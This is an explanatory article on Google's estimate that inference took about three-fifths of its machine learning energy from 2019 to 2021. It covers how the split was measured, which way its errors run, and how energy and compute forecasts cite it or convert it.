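# Google's estimate that inference used about three-fifths of its machine learning energy

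## Training, inference and why Google measured their energy use

From 2019 to 2021, about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning went to running trained models, and about two-fifths went to training. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reported this split in the July 2022 issue of *Computer*, the magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. The estimate used one week of data from April of each year. Eight of the paper's ten authors were at Google, including David Patterson, a computer architect who also held a post at the University of California, Berkeley. Patterson had given the same fractions on 15 February in a company blog post, *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022), and he and his colleagues posted a preprint in April.

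### Terms and units

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs are good enough. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a translation or a chat reply. Google's estimate counts research and development runs as training, along with the final run that produces the model used in a product.

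Most of this work runs on accelerators, chips suited to machine learning. The two kinds relevant here are NVIDIA's GPUs, which began as graphics chips, and TPUs, which Google designs for itself.

People who forecast AI usually measure computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The number of operations can be a poor guide to energy use. Patterson and colleagues point out that fetching data from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation, and that some models run faster than their rivals while doing 2.4 times as many operations. Google's 60/40 split between inference and training is a split of energy, so it can't be read as a split of operations.

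A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a million watt-hours, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. Google as a whole used 15.4 TWh in 2020.

Some of a data centre's electricity never reaches a computer, because cooling takes part of it and equipment loses more in converting voltages. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE: the total energy of the data centre divided by the energy of its computing equipment. In 2020 the industry average was 1.58, an overhead of 58%, while cloud providers managed about 1.1. The energy of a training run is then

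energy = hours × number of processors × average power per processor × PUE.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) estimate that OpenAI used about 1,290 MWh to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. They base this on 14.8 days of training on 10,000 GPUs that drew 330 watts each, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10. The same run would have needed about 1,850 MWh in a data centre of average efficiency. Google's split between training and inference includes data-centre overheads for both.

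### A cost per model and a cost per use

Training uses a large amount of energy once per model, while inference uses energy every time somebody uses the model. In their 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues write the energy of one model as the energy of training plus the number of queries times the energy per query, so the total keeps growing for as long as people use the model. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, describes training as episodic and intensive, and inference as far less intensive per request but enormous in scale.

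A hypothetical model needs 1,000 MWh to train and half a watt-hour to answer a query, and it receives 10 million queries a day. Answering them uses 5 MWh a day, so inference matches the energy used for training after 200 days. After 300 days, inference has used 1,500 MWh, or 60% of the total. If the company then trains a successor of the same size, its total for training doubles and the share of inference drops to 43%, even though the number of queries hasn't fallen.

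A company's split therefore depends on how much it trains and how much its users ask for in the same period, and is not a property of its models. Google was training and serving many models at once, which smooths out the jump in the example, but the 60/40 split is still a ratio between two amounts of work that Google could adjust separately.

### The dispute over one architecture search

Google's measurement came out of a debate about the carbon emissions of machine learning. In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, three researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* to show their colleagues in language processing how their models affected the environment. They ran several well-known models for up to a day each, sampled the chips' power draw, and scaled up by the training times reported in the original papers. They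 then applied a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon emissions per unit of American electricity.

Most of the results were modest. Training the larger version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came to 192 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent (a measure that converts all greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). The figure was far higher for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used this method to find a design they called the Evolved Transformer, and Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. That is about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel, which their table listed as 126,000 pounds.

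In their 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues, who included the people who had run the search, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than Strubell and colleagues had estimated. To save time, the search had tested its candidate designs on a smaller version of the Transformer, with an eighth as much data in each training step, but Strubell and colleagues had assumed the full-size task throughout. This accounted for the larger part of the gap, a factor of 18.7. The rest, a factor of about five, came from the hardware and the data center. Google's TPUs used about 3.3 times less energy for the work than the GPUs assumed in the estimate, and the PUE in Georgia, where the search ran, was 1.10 rather than the assumed 1.58. The local electricity was no cleaner than the American average.

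The mistake was easy to make from outside Google. Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would take 32,623 hours on Google's own chips (TPUs), within a few hours of the figure Google later gave. But there was no public information on how much power a TPU drew, so they left the TPU emissions blank and used a GPU equivalent instead, which introduced the error. Google's researchers conceded that their own side was partly to blame, because the details a reader needed were scattered across several sections of the original paper on the search.

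Readers also mistook the emissions of the search for those of training a model, a confusion that did more harm and was not Strubell's. The table added to it by listing the search under the heading "Training one model". AIwire's *Experts Grapple with AI's Environmental Costs* (2021), a report on a panel where Patterson spoke, described the finding as the footprint of "a single training run". A search of this kind happens once for a whole family of problems, and anyone can reuse the result. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training the Evolved Transformer itself took 120 TPU hours, cost about $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms, some 120,000 times less than five cars. By then more than 1,250 papers had cited Strubell and colleagues on the subject, and Thompson and colleagues had extrapolated from the estimate to a future model whose training would emit as much carbon as New York City does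 in a month.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI's environmental myths that Strubell co-wrote, agrees that the five-cars comparison became a misleading stand-in for AI training in general. It traces the comparison's spread to a tweet of the table by one of the 2019 co-authors and to the press coverage that followed. It also notes that emissions from training large language models have since exceeded the old estimate. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma models, more than four times the estimate, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about forty times.

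Google's figure for the search is plainly the better one, but the wider worry that training would become a serious source of emissions had some basis. The 284 tonnes soon looked small, and the first sign of this was in Google's own correction, the 2021 paper, which put GPT-3 at 552 tonnes. Relations seem to have been friendly. Strubell had suggested that Google's researchers look at the new giant models, and they thanked Strubell for it.

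### What the 2022 paper was for

The 2022 paper extended the argument from one search to the whole field. It recommended four practices: efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, cloud data centres, and locations with clean electricity. It predicted that if everybody adopted them, total carbon emissions from training would level off and then fall before 2030. To be credible, the prediction needed the example of a large company that already followed these practices and had kept its energy use under control, and Google provided one. Machine learning took between 10 and 15% of Google's energy in each of the three April weeks, although its use had grown a great deal. The paper emphasised this result as an answer to what it called "commonly expressed fears".

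The 60/40 split came from the same count. Patterson and colleagues mention it in one sentence of the results and another in the conclusion, where they attribute the size of inference to services with billions of users. They give it as two rounded fractions, the same for all three years, with no error range. The only lesson they draw nearby is for engineers, that using more energy to find and train a model can be worthwhile if the model then uses less energy to run. They do not project the split into later years or suggest that other companies share it. On carbon, they warn that extrapolating from current figures is "fraught with peril". A forecast that uses the split is not necessarily wrong, but Patterson and colleagues did not design the measurement for forecasting.

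### What people believed before

A year earlier, the same group had cited much higher shares for inference. In the 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues wrote that most companies spend more energy on inference than on training, and they gave two examples from 2019, neither of which was about energy. NVIDIA had estimated that inference was 80 to 90% of "the ML workload", and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had claimed that it was 90% of machine learning "demand in the cloud".

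For NVIDIA they cite a March 2019 news report by George Leopold on the launch of an AWS service built on an NVIDIA chip for inference. In the version that ran as AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019), Leopold writes that inference accounts for "an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the cost" of machine learning at scale. The estimate appears next to a remark by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference "is the big market", but Leopold does not explain who made the estimate or how.

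Amazon's number also came from a product launch, for its own inference chip. In AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update*, a December 2019 blog post, Jeff Barr wrote that inference "can account for up to 90% of the cost" of customers' machine learning work, based on what customers had told the company. On a product page for the same service, AWS says up to 90% of infrastructure spending. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, was less specific at the launch event, telling customers who work at scale that "the majority of your costs" are in predictions, according to ZDNet's *AWS announces EC2 instance based on custom-built Inferentia chip*.

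These claims are about money and come from companies that sell inference hardware, and Amazon's is an upper limit drawn from conversations with customers. The 2021 paper, in a paragraph about energy, gives Amazon's "up to 90% of the cost" as "90% of the demand". The claims may well have been fair for some of those customers, but they are almost worthless as evidence of how a large AI developer divides its electricity.

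At the older figures of 80 to 90%, inference uses between four and nine times as much energy as training, but at Google's 60% it uses only one and a half times as much. Patterson and colleagues had illustrated the old view with a model that takes twice the energy to train but 20% less to run. If training uses 10% of the energy and inference 90%, that model reduces the total from 100 units to 92. With Google's measured 40/60 split, the total rises to 128, and the saving on inference would have to reach two-thirds to offset the extra training energy.

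Nobody outside a company like Google could have measured how its machine learning energy was divided between training and inference. An outsider can sometimes reconstruct one training run from a published paper, though the architecture search shows how inaccurate even that can be. Inference is harder to estimate because the outsider would need to know how many queries arrive, which chips handle them, and how much power those chips draw when idle. In 2021 Google's researchers had left inference out because they considered training more isolated and easier to study. Patterson and colleagues described their 2022 result as the first report by a hyperscaler, an operator of very large data centres, of how much of its energy went to machine learning training and inference. Google built the models, ran them for the public and owned the power sensors, so it could measure training and inference in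 the same unit. It also had an interest in the result, at least in the total, and it did not publish the data others would need to repeat the calculation.

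## How Google measured the split and which way its errors run

Patterson and colleagues calculated Google's 60/40 split retrospectively from records of energy and processor use, rather than from an experiment set up to find it. They describe the method in two bullet points and a few sentences.

### The procedure

The team first measured the energy of every TPU and GPU in Google's data centres, along with the servers and network equipment dedicated to them. Accelerators need an ordinary server, called the host, to load data and hand out work. *tf.data service* (Audibert, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper about preparing data for machine learning, explains that Google shares its other machines between users but not its TPU hosts, because bursts of processor load on the hosts would disturb other users' jobs. The team could therefore count all the energy a TPU host used.

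Patterson and colleagues then separated training runs from inference runs on these machines. They write that they "can differentiate" the two but do not explain how.

Inference on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, was harder to measure. Virtually all training and most inference ran on accelerators, but some inference ran on servers that also ran other programs, and a power sensor can't measure each program's use separately. *Google-Wide Profiling* (Rus, Ren and Shi, 2010) had introduced a system that continuously records how software uses the processors in a data centre. The team used this system to find how much CPU time went to the libraries (shared pieces of software) that run trained models, then converted that time into energy using readings from server power sensors. They made no such estimate for training, because no significant training ran on CPUs alone. That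 fits with *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), which later stated that over 90% of Google's training ran on TPUs.

Patterson and colleagues don't discuss whether to count a share of a server's idle power when converting CPU time into energy. A hypothetical server might draw 100 watts when idle and 150 watts at half load. If inference accounts for a fifth of the work at half load, its share could be 30 watts, a fifth of the total, or 10 watts, a fifth of the power above idle. The first method matches how the team treated accelerators, for which it counted the energy of whole machines. The second would make the energy used by CPU inference look smaller than it was.

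The data-centre overheads included in the totals have little effect on the split. If training and inference have the same percentage overhead, it cancels out, and with PUEs around 1.1, any difference between sites would barely change the split.

The team repeated this calculation for each of the three years.

### The results, and what they imply for 2020

Machine learning accounted for 70 to 80% of Google's floating-point operations in the three April weeks, but only 10 to 15% of its energy. The journal article reports the 60/40 split "across all three years", which could mean an average, but Patterson wrote in the February blog post that it held in each year.

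Patterson and colleagues call machine learning's share of Google's energy use stable, but the range of 10 to 15% is too wide to show that. The share could have grown by half, from 10 to 15%, and still been within the range.

Patterson and colleagues write in the preprint that each percentage is a share of Google's energy "for that week", so an annual estimate requires assuming that the April week was typical of its year. If it was, machine learning used between 1.5 and 2.3 TWh of Google's 15.4 TWh in 2020, with 0.9 to 1.4 TWh for inference and 0.6 to 0.9 TWh for training.

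The upper ends of these ranges may be closer to the truth. Patterson and colleagues found that Google's machine learning servers used three to four times as much energy in 2020 as their upper limit for machine learning on all the world's phones, which was 0.6 to 0.9 TWh. For that to be right, the servers must have used about 2.3 TWh. The preprint's figures imply nearly the same total, since it put the limit for phones at 0.4 TWh and the servers at six times that. Either the share in April 2020 was close to 15%, or the team used the top of their range.

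A chart in the slides for a September 2022 talk, *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (Patterson, 2022), shows inference at under 9% of Google's energy use, training at under 6% and everything else at over 85%. These figures agree with the article but aren't a second measurement. Patterson seems to have multiplied the 15% ceiling on machine learning's share by the same rounded fractions, since three-fifths of 15% is 9% and two-fifths is 6%.

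### Errors that inflate inference

Patterson and colleagues say their numbers are probably too high, partly because some of the libraries in the profiling data also serve programs unrelated to machine learning. The method counts all of these libraries' CPU time as inference, so this error can only raise the inference share.

The team may also have counted some host CPUs twice. They had already included each host's energy with its accelerators, and a host that ran one of the inference libraries would appear again in the profiling data. The CPU estimate has no category for training, so the second count goes to inference even when the host belongs to a training job.

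Some of the GPUs were running graphics jobs. This inflates the total for machine learning, but its effect on the split depends on whether the team counted those jobs as training or inference, which they do not say.

A short calculation shows how large the errors would need to be to change the picture. Let *k* be the fraction of the measured energy that the team wrongly counted as inference, either because it was not machine learning at all or because they had counted it already. Taking it out reduces both inference and the total, so the true inference share is

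(0.6 − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.05, inference's share falls from 60% to 58%, and if *k* is 0.1, it falls to 56%. The split becomes even only at *k* = 0.2, which would mean that a third of the energy the team counted as inference was spurious.

Both errors are in the CPU estimate, and they are unlikely to be large enough to make the split even. Most inference ran on accelerators. If that is true of energy as well as of the number of jobs, the CPU estimate was less than half of the inference energy, or under 30% of the total. At least two-thirds of that estimate would have to be wrong to make the split even, although the team had picked the libraries because they run trained models.

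Mislabelled runs would distort the split more than spurious energy would. If a fraction *m* of the measured energy was used for training but recorded as inference, the total stays the same and the true inference share is 0.6 − *m*. If a tenth of the measured energy was mislabelled this way, the true split is even. Training can also be overcounted at the expense of inference, and nothing in the published method shows which error is more likely.

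### Energy outside the count

The estimate probably understates training's energy use because it omits some of the servers that prepare training data, an omission Patterson and colleagues don't mention. Before a model can train on a photograph, for example, a CPU has to read the file, decode it and perhaps crop or distort it. Hosts do much of this work, and the team counted them. But when a host is too slow to keep its accelerators busy, engineers can move the preparation to other servers, which are not dedicated to machine learning and don't appear in the article's list. The fact that no significant training ran solely on CPUs doesn't rule out this omission, because these jobs used CPUs and accelerators together.

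*Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a system for training Google's advertising models in which programs on shared CPU machines prepare the data and send it to the TPUs. Half of the training jobs need no more than 0.7 times the CPU capacity of the TPU hosts for this preparation, but the most demanding tenth need at least 3.5 times that capacity.

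Google's count may have missed some of the energy used to read and prepare training data. *tf.data* (Murray, Klimovic and colleagues, 2021) analysed millions of Google's training jobs over one month of 2020 and found that this work took 30% of the total compute time, a measure that weights each processor's hours by its capability. The 30% figure combines measurements for jobs covering three-quarters of the compute time with an assumed 10% for the others. If, in the extreme case, all of this work happened outside the count and compute time is a fair proxy for energy, the measured training energy would be only 70% of the real amount, and the inference share would drop from 60% to about 51%.

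The actual effect must have been much smaller. Murray and colleagues were still exploring how to move data preparation off the hosts when they wrote, and Google didn't launch its general internal service for this until the second quarter of 2020. That service can't have affected the first of the April samples and could barely have affected the second, though the advertising teams may have had their own arrangements by then. Audibert and colleagues found that about 20% of accelerator use benefited from the extra servers by the time of their paper.

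Engineers also clean and convert data in large batches before a training job starts, and the 30% doesn't include that work. Inference needs data preparation too, and the team would have missed any that ran on shared servers in software other than the inference libraries. The estimate probably omits more training energy than inference energy, but this is less certain than the double counting.

The table gives the inference share that would remain after correcting each kind of error, starting from a measured 60%.

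| Size of the error, as a share of measured energy | Spurious energy counted as inference | Training energy left out | Training labelled as inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 56% | 55% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Patterson and colleagues also left out phones because their count covers only data centres. Their upper limit for machine learning on phones, 0.6 to 0.9 TWh, assumes that it takes at most 1.5% of the energy used by 6.6 billion phones. Those phones run software from many companies, so the figure can't be used to correct Google's. Even if Google were responsible for all of that energy and all of it went to inference, the inference share for 2020 would rise only to between 68 and 75%.

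The count also excludes the energy that goes into making chips, servers and buildings. Patterson and colleagues leave manufacturing to a larger future study, although they suspect it is a bigger climate problem for the industry than running the machines. Including manufacturing energy could move the split either way, depending on how one divides the chips between training and inference.

### What counted as training

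It would be natural to picture the two-fifths for training as the cost of a few enormous models. In 2021 Google trained GLaM, a language model with about 1.2 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3. It was the largest language model of that year, and its training took 456 MWh. That is between 0.05 and 0.07% of the yearly training energy implied by the 2020 figures. Google could have trained more than 1,300 GLaMs with the lower estimate and about 2,000 with the higher. (Patterson and colleagues put GLaM at 0.004% of all Google's energy. With the 15.4 TWh they cite, it comes to 0.003%.)

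The 456 MWh covers a single training task and excludes any experiments that led up to it. Architecture searches don't account for the difference either. The search behind the Evolved Transformer used 7.5 MWh, and the search that found Primer, its faster successor, used 6.2 MWh.

Most of the training energy must have gone to a very large number of less famous jobs. Murray and colleagues found that 13% of the training jobs they studied read more than a terabyte of data each, and that these jobs used over 96% of the computing resources. Among millions of jobs, 13% is hundreds of thousands. Many jobs were variations on one another, as happens when engineers try different settings for a model. In one case, about 50,000 jobs prepared their data in the same way.

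No one type of model dominated Google's third-generation TPUs in April 2019, the month of the first energy sample. Jouppi and colleagues give a breakdown that combines training and inference. Recommendation models and similar networks, which rank advertisements and search results among other things, used 27% of the TPUs. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, used 24%. Recurrent networks, an older design for text and speech, and Transformers used 21% each. By October 2022, Transformers accounted for 57% of the training on the next generation of TPUs.

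Some of the training was continuous. In the advertising system that Kurian and colleagues describe, teams train thousands of models a year. A new model first trains on many months of past data using 64 to 256 TPU chips, which takes a couple of days. It then keeps learning from new data as it arrives, usually on one to four chips. After 128 days of updates on two chips, a model that started with two days on 128 chips will have used as many chip-days on updates as on its initial training. Their account dates from 2025, and the system may have been different in 2019, but continuous updating, like inference, uses energy for as long as the system runs, even if the company postpones its next big model.

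### What three weeks in April can miss

The three samples cover about 2% of the three years. At Google's scale in 2020, there was little risk that a single large training run would distort a sampled week. Machine learning used about 30,000 to 44,000 MWh a week. If an additional run the size of GLaM had fallen entirely within the sampled week, it would have raised training's share from 40% to less than 41%.

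Changes that affect many jobs at once are more of a problem. All three samples were taken in April, so they can't show a seasonal pattern. Demand for search and advertising tends to rise before Christmas. If inference were 20% higher in December than in April and training stayed level, the inference share in December would be 64%. April 2020 was also unusual because much of the world was in lockdown and people were using online services in new ways.

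After rounding, the split was the same in all three weeks, which is somewhat reassuring because three samples would probably have shown any large swings from week to week. The rounded fractions are too coarse to show how closely the weeks agreed.

### What Google did not publish

The estimate of "about three-fifths" has no error range or separate figures for each year. Somebody choosing among simple fractions would probably call 54% a half and 65% two-thirds, which suggests that the measured values lay between about 55% and 63%. The rounding could hide a change of several percentage points from 2019 to 2021, which would matter to anyone who wants to know where the split was heading.

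The rule for labelling runs would be the most useful thing to know, because the split is so sensitive to it. Some jobs are hard to classify as either training or inference. Murray and colleagues mention knowledge distillation, in which one model runs inference to produce material for training another. Engineers also run unfinished models to test them. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's TPUs, sorts the work into training, real-time serving of users, and bulk inference, which processes large batches without a user waiting. This scheme is sensible, but there is no evidence that Patterson's team used it, and it does not settle where distillation belongs.

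Idle chips pose a similar problem. According to the same study, training load is fairly constant, while the load from real-time serving rises and falls with user demand, so a service needs spare chips for its busiest hours. The measurement covered all TPUs and GPUs, including idle ones. If the team assigned idle chips' energy to the service that had reserved them, inference's share went up. If it instead divided that energy in proportion to active use, some of the energy used to keep services ready was counted as training.

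Finally, Google Cloud rents accelerators to outside customers. A count of all TPUs and GPUs in Google's data centres should include these, but Patterson and colleagues do not say whether it did, or how they would have distinguished customers' training from their inference. A forecaster therefore cannot remove customers' jobs to find the split for Google's own models.

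## How forecasts use the figure and where the conversion goes wrong

Writers on AI's energy use have cited Google's 60/40 split between inference and training mainly as background, to show that inference matters. Three forecasts of computing power depend directly on such a split, but they take it from other sources. Readers are therefore more likely to see the 60% figure in reports on electricity demand, which sometimes leave out its date or Google's name.

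### Evidence that inference matters

Alex de Vries, who studies the energy use of digital technology, argued in a 2023 commentary in *Joule*, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, that researchers paid too little attention to inference. Of 98 papers in a review of the field, 49 dealt with training and only 17 with inference. De Vries cited Google's 60% as one sign that inference could use more energy than training. Another was an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which implied that ChatGPT's servers used 564 MWh a day. At that rate, ChatGPT would take less than two and a half days to use as much energy as training GPT-3 did.

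De Vries also gave a counterexample, the open language model BLOOM, which used 433 MWh in training and only 0.9 MWh to answer about 231,000 requests. At that rate, it would have needed about 109 million requests to use as much energy as its training did. De Vries concluded that the general balance between training and inference was an open question, and Google's figure is good enough evidence for such a modest argument. But De Vries's wording is a little too broad, because energy use "from 2019 to 2021" suggests three years of data instead of three weeks.

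The same commentary estimates that if Google had answered every search with a model like ChatGPT, it would have needed another 29.2 TWh a year, more than ten times what machine learning used at Google in 2021. Adding that to the 2021 figures raises inference's share from 60% to about 97%. De Vries thought such a rapid change unlikely, partly because NVIDIA couldn't have supplied the servers.

The figure reached power companies through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research with them. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a forecast of electricity demand from American data centres, divides AI's energy use into 10% for developing models, 30% for training them and 60% for using them. It gives no year or company for this breakdown and cites five works together: the 2022 paper by Patterson and colleagues, Strubell and colleagues' 2019 paper, a study of data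 centre growth, Stanford's AI Index and a survey of machine learning on embedded devices. The 60% probably comes from Google, whose training category would cover both development and training in EPRI's breakdown. But Patterson and colleagues did not divide their two-fifths, so the 10% and 30% need another source. An error in this breakdown would have little effect on EPRI's forecast, which takes its growth rates of 3.7 to 15% a year from market projections and expert assessments.

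EPRI handled the figure better a year later. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which it prepared with the research organisation Epoch AI, names Google, gives the period and calls the disclosure "relatively outdated". The split between training and inference matters more in this report because it affects where power companies will need to supply electricity. Large training runs need big clusters of connected chips, while a company can spread inference over many sites and perhaps shift it when the grid is under strain. After comparing Google with Facebook and OpenAI, EPRI concludes that the future split is unclear.

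The report's summary is less precise. It describes OpenAI and Google as having "similar power allocations", but OpenAI's figures are projected spending from a press report. Excluding research, 60% of that spending is for training and 40% is for inference, whereas Google used more energy for inference than for training. The two splits are similar only in that both are fairly close to even.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, measured the power that servers with NVIDIA's H100 chips draw. In an appendix, they report that past estimates of inference's share of energy use range from 35 to 60%, with Google's the highest, and rightly warn that the data predate the mass use of language models. The 35% is doubtful, because they credit it to the BLOOM paper, but the energy figures that de Vries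 took from that paper give inference a share of 0.2%. They also describe the range as one for individual models, whereas Google's 60% covers the whole company.

### Lost dates and changed denominators

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, writes in *Energy-AI Nexus* that inference "currently" takes about 60% of data centre energy and training 30%. Google's 60% was a share of its machine learning energy only. Inference took between 6 and 9% of all Google's energy.

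ADNOC's version can't be right for data centres in general. EPRI cites two estimates that AI used about 15% of the world's data centre electricity in 2024. Even if that share had tripled since, all of AI would still use less than 60%.

ADNOC's 60 and 30 are closer to EPRI's 2024 breakdown than to Google's 60 and 40. ADNOC also lists experimentation as a third kind of work, much as EPRI lists development. ADNOC may therefore have drawn on EPRI rather than misread Google's paper, but this is only a guess because it gives no source beside the numbers.

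Other writers extend the finding beyond Google. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Patterson and colleagues noted that most organisations spend more energy serving models than training them. They wrote something similar in 2021, based on NVIDIA's and Amazon's claims about cost, but their 2022 measurement covers only Google.

Other sources give much higher figures. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing for an international dialogue on AI policy, cites "some estimates" that inference takes as much as 80 to 90% of AI's computing power. The 2019 claims about cost used the same range, but the two may not share an origin, and computing power is a different unit from cost. News sites have credited Epoch AI with another range, 60 to 80%, but EPRI's 2025 report, which Epoch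 AI helped to prepare, gives no such range in its discussion of the split. Forecasters should find out who estimated either range, for what year and in what unit, before using it.

Two papers from May 2026 contradict each other. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* attributes the "vast majority" of AI's energy footprint to inference, based on unspecified data from hyperscalers. *From Barrier to Bridge*, which is about data centres and the power grid, puts inference at "a minority of AI compute energy". Neither gives a percentage. The second paper predicts that inference will catch up, but the disclosures it cites as evidence cover revenue and computing time, not energy.

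### Converting energy into operations

Forecasters often have a budget in FLOPs and want to know how much of it will go to training. Multiplying the budget by 40%, training's share of Google's machine learning energy, gives the right answer only if training and inference use the same energy per operation.

A workload's share of energy can be very different from its share of operations. Machine learning did 70 to 80% of Google's floating-point operations on 10 to 15% of its energy, so Google used 13 to 36 times as much energy per floating-point operation outside machine learning as within it. Much of that gap exists because other programs do little floating-point arithmetic and use their energy for other work, such as moving and storing data. Training and inference are far more alike, but even a smaller difference in energy per operation is enough to distort a conversion from energy to operations.

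Let *e* be inference's energy share, and let *r* be the energy per operation in inference divided by the energy per operation in training. Inference's operations share is then

(*e* / *r*) / (*e* / *r* + 1 − *e*).

If inference uses twice as much energy per operation as training, *r* is 2. Of every 100 units of energy, the 60 for inference then power only 30 units of operations, while the 40 for training power 40. Inference's share of operations is 30 out of 70, or 43%. If inference instead uses half as much energy per operation as training, its 60 units power 120 units of operations, and its share is 75%. Google's energy split is therefore compatible with either inference or training accounting for most of the operations.

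Language models probably have a high *r*. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes far more energy than arithmetic. Serving several users at once spreads the energy of each fetch across them, but requests don't always arrive close enough together for this. In training, the chip can process long stretches of text at once.

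*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that chips serving users run at 10% of their peak arithmetic rate, compared with 30% for a leading company's computing as a whole. If a chip drew the same power at both rates, *r* would be 3, and a 60% share of energy would mean a 33% share of operations. Chips draw less power when they do less arithmetic, so the real effect is smaller.

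The age of the chips also affects the conversion, since inference can run on older ones, as ADNOC points out. Google's 2021 chip, the TPU v4, was 2.4 times as energy-efficient as the TPU v2 it used in 2019, according to Patterson and colleagues. If a company trained on the newer chip and served users on the older one, with no other difference, inference could use 60% of the energy but perform only 38% of the operations.

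Companies can lower *r* by running a trained model with less precise numbers, which take less energy to process, or on chips designed only for inference. Dean expects them to do both. Lower precision also complicates the counting, since an 8-bit floating-point operation and a 16-bit one each count as one FLOP, while integer operations don't count as FLOPs. Patterson and colleagues did not publish energy per operation for training or inference, so nobody outside Google can calculate inference's share of its operations.

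A forecaster who starts from electricity can avoid the conversion by multiplying training energy by the operations that training hardware performs per unit of energy. Even then, the manufacturer's power rating is a poor substitute for measured power. Newkirk and colleagues found that H100 servers drew no more than 76% of their rated power on average, even during demanding training.

### Converting energy into cost

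Cost shares also differ from energy shares, because most of the money is spent on equipment. EPRI estimates that NVIDIA's B200 chip costs $30,000 to $40,000 and draws close to 2 kilowatts. Over four years of continuous use, it would consume about 70,000 kilowatt-hours. At a hypothetical 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $5,600, less than a fifth of the chip's price. EPRI also assumes that chips are only half of what companies invest in AI data centres. The cost of a job therefore depends mostly on how many chips it occupies and for how long.

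Spare capacity makes inference's share of cost larger than its share of energy. Suppose training chips always run at full power, while chips that serve users are busy half the time and draw 40% of full power when idle. A serving chip then uses 70% as much energy as a training chip but costs just as much to own, so a 60% share of energy becomes a 68% share of cost. For a company that serves users on old chips it has already paid for, inference's share of cost could instead be smaller than its share of energy.

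Chip prices also complicate the conversion. Dean estimates that in 2024 Microsoft spent about $39,000 for the computing power of one H100, while Google spent about $22,000 because it designs its own chips. If a company trains on one supplier's chips and serves users on another's, the split of its costs between training and inference partly reflects the suppliers' profit margins.

### Forecasts that assume a split

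AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research during 2027. For this scenario, Dean assigns 40% of a leading company's computing to training runs from 2024 to 2026, falling to 20% by the end of 2027. Dean calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast" and reasons from OpenAI's clusters, without mentioning Google's split.

The reasoning doesn't fully support the 40% figure. For 2024, Dean describes a four-month training run and two and a half months of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), each on 100,000 chips, for a total of 650,000 chip-months. Dean estimates that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 chips that year, or 3 million chip-months, so the two jobs account for only 22% of the total. Other runs that Dean doesn't describe would have to make up the difference.

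In Dean's breakdown for 2024, training runs take 40%, which happens to match Google's two-fifths, but serving users takes only 33%. Generating artificial training data takes 20%, and experiments, research automation and monitoring share the remaining 7%. Google counted research and development as training. By that definition, Dean's training share is 65% if data generation and research automation count as development, and 44% if they count as inference. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 training runs will take 20% and serving users only 13%, so counting everything other than training as service to users would greatly overstate the users' share.

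Dean's percentages are also shares of chips, not operations. If chips serving users ran at 10% of their peak rate and all others at 30%, the 40% of chips used for training in 2024 would have performed 51% of the operations.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the thresholds governments use in regulation, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act. Kumar and Manning multiply projected total computing by the training share, then distribute the result among models of different sizes. For the training share, they adopt Dean's 40% for 2025 and 2026, then use 30% for 2027 and 2028 because they consider the drop to 20% an aggressive scenario. They apply the share only to models that companies release publicly, which is a narrower category than Dean's.

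They rely on the split again, less visibly, in one of their two estimates of growth in total AI computing. That estimate is based only on computing for training, which grew by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023. To extend it to all AI work, they assume that the split between training and inference stayed roughly constant. They offer no evidence for this, though Google's unchanged fractions from 2019 to 2021 would have given it a little support.

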